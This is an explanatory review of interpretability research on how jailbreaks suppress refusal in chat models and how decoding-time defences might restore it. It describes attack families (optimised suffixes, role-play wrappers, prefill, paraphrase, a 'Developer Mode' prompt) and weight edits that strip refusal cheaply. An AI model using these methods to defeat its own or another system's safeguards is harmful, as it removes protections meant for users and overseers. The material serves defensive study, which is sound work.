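# Latent refusal in jailbroken language models, and defences that use it during generation

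## How chat models refuse and how jailbreaks stop them

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages from users. Part of that training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions on breaking into a house. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

A successful jailbreak changes a chat model's answer but may leave some of the underlying computation unchanged. Since about 2023, researchers have looked inside jailbroken models for signs that the model still represents a request as harmful, or still tends toward refusing it, while it complies. If these signs appear while the model is writing, a defence could act on them before the answer is complete. Judging whether such a defence could work requires some knowledge of how a chat model produces an answer and what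 it means to find a concept inside one.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

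P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model generates a 300-token answer in 300 steps, and a defender who controls the software can intervene at any of them. A decoding-time intervention is any action that changes, checks or halts the answer while the model is generating it.

*Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that a chat model continues a conversation as it would any other sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence, adding control tokens that show who is speaking. The sequence ends with the assistant header, the tokens that mark where the model's answer begins. Without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. (Llama 2 has no separate header, so the marker that closes the user's instruction serves the same purpose.) The same software lets a caller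 supply the start of the answer, such as an opening bracket when the answer must be in a data format. The model continues from that text exactly as it would from its own.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream". The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, which is typical of the smaller open models in this literature.

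Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, lets the computation at each token use only that token and earlier ones. The last token of the prompt is therefore the only prompt position with access to the entire input, which is why so many studies take their measurements there. Later tokens also cannot change the activations of tokens the model has already processed, so software can store the attention data of past tokens and reuse it at every step, as Hugging Face's *Caching* guide describes. The activations that a harmful request produced at the prompt therefore stay the same while the model writes a compliant answer, and each new token can still use them. A defence can find new evidence only at the new tokens.

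### Directions, probes and steering

Many concepts appear to vary along a line in the space of activations, and such a line is called a direction. The usual way to find one for harmfulness or refusal is to collect activations for harmful and for harmless prompts, at the same layer and token position, and to subtract the averages:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (4, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless prompts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is u = v/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a new activation h = (2, 6) onto u measures how far h extends in that direction, and equals h · u = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0. The harmful mean projects to 6.4 and the harmless mean to 1.4, so the new prompt looks harmful. Many papers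 instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of h and is about 0.95 here.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A threshold at 3.9, halfway between the two projected means, would be one, but researchers more often fit the weights by logistic regression. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

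Two changes to the activation are standard. Ablation removes the component along the direction, h′ = h − (h · u)u, which turns (2, 6) into (−1.6, 1.2), a vector whose projection onto u is zero. Addition pushes the activation along the direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength; with α = 1 it moves the harmless mean (1, 1) to the harmful mean (4, 5). Both are forms of activation steering. Researchers have to make some choices, including which token position to read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

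### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction governs refusal. They examined 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They kept the resulting vector that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else.

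Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the team ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

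The team then made the ablation permanent by editing the models' weights. The edit cost under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores on most general tests barely changed. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 per cent. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) but only 22.6 per cent with it, so that model could evidently still refuse after the direction was removed.

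Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B on harmful instructions alone, the same instructions with a random suffix, and the same instructions with a suffix optimised to defeat refusal. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with no suffix or a random one, but dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix. The attention of the components that contributed most to the direction had shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This experiment covered only one suffix and one small model, but Coalson and Hong (2026) have since found the pattern more widely. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, they ran six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83 per cent. Ablating the direction still disabled refusal on the four models they tried.

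The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues showing that families of directions can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet adding almost any of the 11 had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and mainly the wording of the refusals differed. The choice of direction mattered more for ablation. Removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal often left most other refusals in place, whereas removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of refusals. For a defender who wants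 to add refusal, the exact choice of direction may therefore matter less than how to avoid adding it on harmless prompts.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusals come at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1 per cent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time. When they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent, because text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to comply.

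Safety training can therefore make a model much safer by making a stock refusal opening more likely, without changing the rest of the response. To test whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

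A chat model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push this product towards zero by lowering only the first factor. The second may stay close to one, in which case the model is still very likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started. Ordinary training data do little to correct this. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through, and a model that already refuses at once hardly ever produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

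A prefill attack exploits the gap by forcing the model's answer to begin with compliant or harmful text. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1 per cent of cases when its answer began with five harmful tokens, and in 57.0 per cent when it began with 40. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. After this training, prefill attacks succeeded in 2.8 to 4.5 per cent of cases, though the test favoured the defence because its prefills were no longer than those in the training examples. The success rate of an optimised-suffix attack on the same instructions fell only from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, which suggests that shallow training accounts for less of that attack's success.

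These measurements come from small models of 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, though it relies on Qi and colleagues for this claim. The finding is also encouraging for defences that work during generation, because when a model begins to comply, the jailbreak may have changed only the opening of its response, and the model might refuse if it could start again.

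### Families of jailbreak

Five families of attack recur in the experiments.

- Optimised suffixes are strings, usually unreadable, that a search program tunes until the model is likely to open its answer with agreement.
- Paraphrase attacks reword the request so that it sounds acceptable, sometimes with a second language model that revises the wording after each failure.
- Role-play attacks set the request in a fiction or give the model a persona that has no rules.
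- Code and cipher attacks hide the request in a programming task or in scrambled or encoded text.
- Prefill attacks leave the request as it is and dictate the start of the answer.

Some jailbreaks need more access to the model than others. The best-known suffix search needs the model's weights to compute gradients, while a role-play prompt needs only a chat window. Different families of jailbreak also leave different traces inside the model, according to *HARC* (2026), so a signal that survives one may not survive another.

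### How researchers score attacks and defences

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer | 30 harmful answers to 100 requests: 30% |
| Defence success rate | Share of harmful requests that end in a safe output; for a detector, the share it flags | 70 safe outputs from 100 requests: 70% |
| True-positive rate | Share of harmful inputs that a detector flags | 90 of 100: 90% |
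| False-positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that a detector flags as harmful | 20 of 1,000: 2% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one | 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect |

Attack success rates depend on how the answers are judged. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and also had a safety classifier rate the content, since an answer without a refusal phrase may still be harmless nonsense. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Coalson and Hong used HarmBench's own classifier. Because the judges differ, a gap of a few percentage points between two papers may not reflect a real difference in attack success.

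AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent raises about 22 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. AUROC can also overstate how well a probe works when the test data resemble its training set, because a direction can respond to surface features of the wording, as the forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it sounds harmful, and researchers measure it separately on prompts written to provoke it.

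### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model knows the request is harmful" can mean several things. One is that the model registers harm, meaning that an observer can use some of its internal activity, called a harmfulness signal, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe that stays accurate on unfamiliar data is enough to establish this.

It may mean that the model leans toward refusing. This requires a refusal signal, which is internal activity that pushes the model to decline. The evidence has to show that the activity has this effect, for example through ablation or a raised probability of refusal words. Refusal can be called latent when the visible answer complies but such a signal is present inside the model or an intervention can re-trigger it.

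Or it may mean that a defence can use the model's leaning towards refusal to make a jailbroken answer end in a refusal, while letting ordinary answers through. Only testing the defence can show this.

Harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse because the standard method, a difference of means, uses harmful prompts that the model mostly also refuses. The resulting vector may capture harm, refusal or a mix of both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal direction could represent "harm" or "danger". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports jailbreaks that weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

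A refusal after an intervention is also weak evidence that the model was already inclined to refuse. Gemma 7B refused to discuss yoga after a refusal vector was added, and a base model gave mostly safe answers when they began with an apology. The intervention alone can explain both results. A defence that makes a jailbroken model refuse may therefore have revealed a latent refusal or created a new one, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with the same intervention's effect on harmless requests.

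## What the model still registers after reading a jailbreak prompt

A chat model computes activations for every token of the prompt before it writes the first token of its answer. A defender can therefore check these activations for signs of harm or refusal before the model generates any harmful text. In most experiments, a successful jailbreak weakens the refusal signal in the last few tokens of the prompt. The harmfulness signal persists more often, mainly at the tokens of the request itself, although some attacks suppress it too.

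### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has access to the full instruction at both positions, so any difference in activations must arise while it processes the template tokens.

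The team sorted instructions without jailbreaks by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones formed two reference clusters, and the team checked which cluster the model's mistakes resembled. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it had refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, this pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them. Among the nearby positions, instructions grouped by harm only at the last instruction token.

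Subtracting cluster means gives a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They told the model what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their worked examples show the pattern:

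| Request | Unsteered reply | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases. For the bomb request, "No" meant that the request could not cause harm, which a cautious model should not say. The refusal direction appears to promote negative words whatever the question. In the comments on the team's forum post, a reader objected that replying "No" is different from declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal. A strong refusal signal may therefore show only that the model is about to use such words. That could still be enough for a defence, because a forced apology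 worked well on Qi and colleagues' base model.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same cluster comparison to jailbreak prompts. At the last prompt token, these prompts generally resembled accepted instructions. At the last instruction token, some still strongly resembled harmful instructions and others did not. The harmfulness signal remains largely in place under some attacks, including persuasion attacks, which argue for the request in ordinary language. A detector built on the signal recognised 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts on Qwen2. The signal also changed little when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. However, the harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a direction computed from one category may miss harm in another.

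### Role-play with the request left intact

Role-play jailbreaks allow a closer comparison because they can leave the request's wording unchanged. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests from two similar sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both versions in four role-play wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a simulated attack by a security team, and a historical case study. Each wrapper began with a persona and a scenario, followed by the request and then instructions about the task and output.

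Wrapping the harmful AdvBench requests in role-play prompts cut the average refusal rate from 88 to 6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 97 to 6 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 99 to 0 per cent in Qwen3 14B. The rate for Gemma 2 9B fell from 53 to 4 per cent, but the keyword screen probably missed many of its refusals. When a language model graded a later set of Gemma's answers, the refusal rate for unwrapped requests was 99 per cent. The unwrapped prompts for Llama and Qwen also had a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, so role-play may not account for the entire drop.

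To measure what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, once for the plain prompts (the contrast r) and once for the wrapped prompts (the contrast d). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of one means the wrapped contrast extends as far along r as the plain contrast does, and zero means it has no component along r. For example, if r is (3, 4), a wrapped contrast of (3, 3) scores 21/25 = 0.84, while (1, 0) scores 3/25 = 0.12. The score is called harmfulness retention when it is computed from the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is computed from the tokens of the assistant header.

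The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers. "Refusal lost" covers requests the model refused when plain but not when wrapped, and "refusal kept" covers those it refused both times. Qwen3 has no figures in the last column because it refused none of the wrapped requests.

| Model | Request set | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
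|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | AdvBench | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.09 | – |

In every model, most of the contrast remained at the request but little of it remained at the header. More remained at the header when the model still refused than when it did not, and this difference persisted when Chowdhury and colleagues used the same reference contrast for both groups and excluded wrappers with few refusals. The header contrast was shorter than the plain contrast and pointed in a different direction. In Llama on AdvBench, it was 29 per cent as long as the plain contrast and had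 a cosine similarity of 0.47 with it. At the request, the corresponding figures were 99 per cent and 0.81.

The two scores measure less than their names suggest. Both subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean and differ only in where they are measured, so a low refusal transfer does not by itself identify a refusal signal. Part of the result follows from how attention works, because text after the request cannot alter the activations at the request. But the persona and the scenario came before the request and could have altered those activations, so it is a real finding that the contrast stayed at 0.75 or above. This figure is an average, however, and does not show how many individual requests a defender could still recognise as harmful.

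### Restoring refusal at the assistant header

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the loss at the header matters by putting the missing part of the contrast back. At one layer, they added it to the activation h of every header token in a wrapped harmful prompt:

h′ = h + α(r − d)

With its best settings, the repair made Llama refuse every request in both sets that the wrappers had made it answer. On AdvBench, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent, depending on the wrapper, and Qwen2.5 refused 71 to 100 per cent. The repair was less predictable on Qwen3, raising its refusal rate by 99 percentage points for the simulated attack and 100 for the historical case study, but only 0.2 for the military briefing. The opposite edit, removing the component along r from the headers of plain harmful prompts, stopped Llama's refusals on at least 95 per cent of the AdvBench requests in each group.

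These figures show that activations at the header control refusal, but they are weaker evidence that the jailbroken model was still inclined to refuse. They are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the edit was tested on the same requests used to compute the contrasts. Setting α to 1 restores the average contrast at that layer, but the best settings ranged from 1.5 to 3, which made the contrast larger than in the plain prompts. A related edit, which moved header activations towards their average in prompts without the scenario, raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. At these strengths, this kind of edit partly creates the inclination to refuse, rather than only restoring it.

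Chowdhury and colleagues tested a narrower intervention on Llama, using activations from the same request instead of an average vector. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. At the header tokens in one layer, they replaced the outputs of three heads with those the same heads had produced when the prompt lacked the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points, and replacing randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect. Changing the outputs of a few heads can thus undo much of the jailbreak without changing the prompt.

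The wrapper's parts depend on one another for their effect. In the three models that the team tested first, adding the scenario to a plain request raised the rate of harmful answers by only 5 points, but adding it to a request that already included the task and output instructions raised the rate by 39 points. A defence that looks for one suspicious part, such as a persona, would miss much of what makes the wrapper work.

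### Where refusal begins in a plain request

The assistant header comes at the end of a process that starts earlier in the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the start of this process with causal tracing. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones change the output. They saved Qwen2.5 3B's activations on the prompt "How to make a bomb?" Then they ran the model on "How to make a cake?" and replaced its activations with those from the bomb prompt, one token and three neighbouring layers at a time. If the model refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

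The tokens before "bomb" and "cake" are identical in the two prompts, so copying their activations had no effect. Copying activations at "bomb" caused refusals even from the early layers, but this does little more than put the word into the prompt. The result at the next token, the question mark, is more informative. Copying its early-layer activations did almost nothing, while copying its middle-layer activations had a strong effect, so the model must have added information there that the punctuation mark itself does not carry. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

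Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, aligned at the harmful word. The effect was again strongest just after that word and moved into deeper layers as the distance from it grew. In a follow-up with 160 pairs on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the token just after the harmful word with the last token of the prompt. In Llama, copying the token just after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60 per cent of cases at the best layers, and copying the last token caused it in about 30 per cent. The difference disappeared with windows of six tokens. The prompts were so short that a six-token window at the end also included the tokens near the harmful word.

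Hu and colleagues argue from these results that studies which read only the last token miss the strongest signal. But their test may underestimate the signal at that token. When they changed one position near the end, all the other tokens still described a cake, and the model could draw on them as it continued. Some edits produced an answer that began with "I'm", as an apology would, but continued with "happy". The activation may have carried a refusal signal strong enough to produce the first word of a refusal but not the rest of the sentence.

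The team calls the pattern a refusal trajectory, but causal tracing cannot show whether the activation after "bomb" already encodes refusal or instead encodes information about harm that later tokens turn into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction leads to refusal, which fits both explanations. They also found that harmfulness is readable at the end of the instruction and refusal only after the template tokens, which favours the second explanation.

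### What a suffix can and cannot erase

Hu and colleagues traced plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. They extend their finding to suffix attacks by arguing that a suffix, however well optimised, cannot change the activations at the tokens before it. The same argument covers prefill attacks, because the forced text comes after the entire prompt.

In a suffix attack, the guarantee covers only the tokens before the suffix. Hu and colleagues found the peak at the token after the harmful word. In "How to make a bomb?" that token is the question mark, which precedes any suffix. But if a request ends on the harmful word, the next token is part of the suffix, which the attacker controls. The last token of the user's message is also part of the suffix, so a defender who reads harmfulness there doesn't benefit from the guarantee. The defender would have to read earlier tokens, but will not usually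 know where the request stops and the suffix starts.

The argument does not apply when an attack rewrites the request or puts text before it. A role-play introduction can alter every activation in the request that follows, and a paraphrase replaces the tokens. Experiments are then needed to determine whether the signal survives. The retention scores in the role-play study are encouraging, and Hu and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that searches for natural-sounding role-play prompts. A future attacker could still search for introductory text that weakens the signal.

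A suffix makes the model comply without changing the request's activations, so it must act on later tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, identified these tokens in Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,000 successful suffix attacks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. When they did this to the template tokens just before the answer, nearly all the attacks failed and the model refused. Doing the same to other groups had this effect only occasionally.

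Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix worked only by making the answer open with agreement, such as "Sure". They forced the answer to begin that way and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60 per cent of the previously successful attacks still failed. In the reverse experiment, they took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request, and copied attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

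They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. Optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In one example, the contribution of a request for bomb-making instructions began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar shift of attention from instruction to suffix in a different small model.

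The blocking experiment is better evidence of latent refusal than the role-play repair because it adds no refusal vector. The model refused once the template tokens could no longer draw on the suffix. This is partly unsurprising, since those tokens then receive much the same information as in the plain request, which the model refuses. Even so, the experiment shows that the suffix left intact whatever the model needs in order to refuse, but kept it from having its usual effect on the tokens just before the answer.

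### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between attacks. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore examines how few internal changes would make a particular jailbreak fail. Its method, LOCA, starts from a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. LOCA lines up the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request where the lengths differ. It then copies parts of the refused prompt's activations into the jailbreak's.

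To make each change interpretable, LOCA copies only the component along a single direction from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each token i and direction v, LOCA estimates the effect of a change as:

effect = (gᵢ · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

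The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the difference between the two prompts' predictions for the first answer token. The first factor is therefore the rate at which that difference changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far copying the component would move the activation. LOCA applies the change that should reduce the difference most, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

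Kumar and Ahuja tested the method on successful attacks from a collection covering 35 jailbreak techniques. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes on average were enough to make the first answer token match the refusal, and the method succeeded every time at layer 7. Two earlier methods mostly failed even after 20 changes. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, in layers from the 36th onwards.

The location of LOCA's changes depends on the layer, as the other studies would suggest. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's message. At layer 7, it selected neither message tokens nor template tokens much more often. At layer 15, it selected template tokens more often, though some punctuation marks in the message still mattered. Information relevant to refusal appears to move from the request towards the end of the prompt through successive layers.

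In one case, Llama received an AutoDAN prompt with instructions to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and a request for ways to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept that responds to harmful requests, at a token of the assistant header, and the other weakened a concept associated with harmless requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. At layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last strengthened a concept that seemed to stand for harmless questions, and they suspect that they misread that concept.

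A few changes can be enough to make the model refuse, which suggests that a jailbroken model can be close to refusing. But each change brings in material from a prompt that the model refused, so LOCA cannot show that the same material was still present in the jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja also measured success mainly by the first token, and they found cases where this gave the wrong result for the full answer.

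### Jailbreaks that weaken the harmfulness signal

Kumar and Ahuja describe a different explanation of jailbreaks, from Ball and colleagues, in which the prompt succeeds by making the request look less harmful inside the model. Ball and colleagues found that activations at the end of many successful jailbreak prompts extend less far along a harmfulness direction. Kumar and Ahuja contrast this with an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks. If Ball and colleagues are right about most attacks, the harmfulness signal will be weaker on the successful jailbreaks that a defence based on it most needs to catch.

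The token position at which researchers measure activations may explain part of the disagreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that most studies of this type, including Ball and colleagues', use the last token before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this position group prompts by whether the model refuses them rather than by whether they are harmful. A direction computed there from harmful and harmless prompts could therefore be mostly a refusal direction, and a lower reading would then mean that refusal had weakened.

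Attacks affect models differently even when researchers study them in the same way, so measurement cannot explain all the differences between findings. *HARC* reports that the role-play prompt DAN suppresses the model's refusal signal before the answer but preserves its harmfulness signal, the paraphrase attack PAIR does the reverse, and the programming attack CodeAttack suppresses both. A low harmfulness signal after a paraphrase may be an accurate response to misleading text, in which case a defence may have no hidden recognition of harm to recover.

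Chowdhury and colleagues used only English requests. The gap between harmful and harmless activations may be narrower in languages that safety training covered poorly, so a threshold set on English prompts could miss even undisguised harmful requests in another language.

Encoded requests are the hardest case for a defence that checks the prompt. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a request in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, may not trigger their refusal trajectory if the model fails to decode it. In that case, the model is also unlikely to answer the request usefully. The greater danger is a model that decodes the request while writing its answer, because the harmful content may not be readable in the activations until then.

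## What the model registers while it writes a harmful answer

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful content. A harmfulness signal that was absent while the model read the prompt may therefore appear once it starts writing. Activations at answer tokens are harder to interpret than those at prompt tokens, though, because they also reflect the words the model has just produced.

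### Directions from answer tokens

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the answer as well as from the prompt. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: harmless answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers. Because the model refuses plain harmful requests, they obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. Before scaling to length one, the two answer directions are:

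harmfulness = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

Refusals and harmful answers both respond to harmful prompts, so the second subtraction should remove much of the topic's effect. The harmfulness and refusal directions still overlap, with a cosine similarity at layer 27 of 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 in Qwen2.5 7B. The positive values mean that refusals lie even further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. A high harmfulness reading could therefore partly reflect refusal, especially in Qwen.

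The team then measured successful jailbreaks of three types. The table describes Llama's activations at layer 27, before the answer and during it.

| Attack | Harmfulness before | Refusal before | Harmfulness during | Refusal during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (role-play) | Strong | Suppressed | Strong | Strong |
| PAIR (paraphrase) | Below harmless prompts | Present | Strong | Strong |
| CodeAttack (programming task) | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate | Moderate |

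PAIR is the clearest example of why a defender might want to read the answer. At the prompt, its reworded requests registered as less harmful than ordinary harmless ones, which the team attributes to their resemblance to educational questions. During the answer, the harmfulness signal was strong. DAN and PAIR differed less clearly in Qwen, where readings on both directions stayed moderate to high before the answer under both attacks.

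The recovery may be less complete than it appears in the table. Chua and colleagues measured each type of prompt at the answer token where its signal peaked, so the signal may have been strong only briefly. The harmfulness direction also comes from harmful answers, so new harmful answers would score high on it even if it tracked only their subject matter. CodeAttack's reading may similarly be weaker because its answers are written as code, whereas the direction was computed from prose.

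Subject matter is a weaker explanation for the strong refusal readings, because the refusal direction separates refusals from harmful answers. The team concludes that the refusal signal returns too late to change an answer the prompt has already started. The measurements show that the signal and the harmful answer occur together, but cannot show why the model continues. The team found similar answer directions in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models, but compared the attacks only on Llama and Qwen.

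### Training a link between harm and refusal

If a jailbroken model registers harm without refusing, training that links the two signals should make jailbreaks fail more often. Chua and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuning method, also called HARC. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two prompt directions. The training penalty is:

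penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

A prompt with similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training strengthens only its refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, any positive similarity adds to the penalty. The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 answer tokens, using the answer directions. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Each half of the penalty depends on only one direction, so training raises both signals on the same examples without directly making one trigger the other.

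Across four attacks, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B. The team calls this score the attack success rate, but it is GPT-4o's average grade on a scale of 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

To find out which part of the training mattered, the team built it up from its components and tested each version on three of the attacks:

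| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Written refusals | 0.180 | 0.312 |
| Written refusals and stable harmless answers | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, with coupling at the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, with coupling at the answer | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| The same, with coupling at both | 0.120 | 0.173 |

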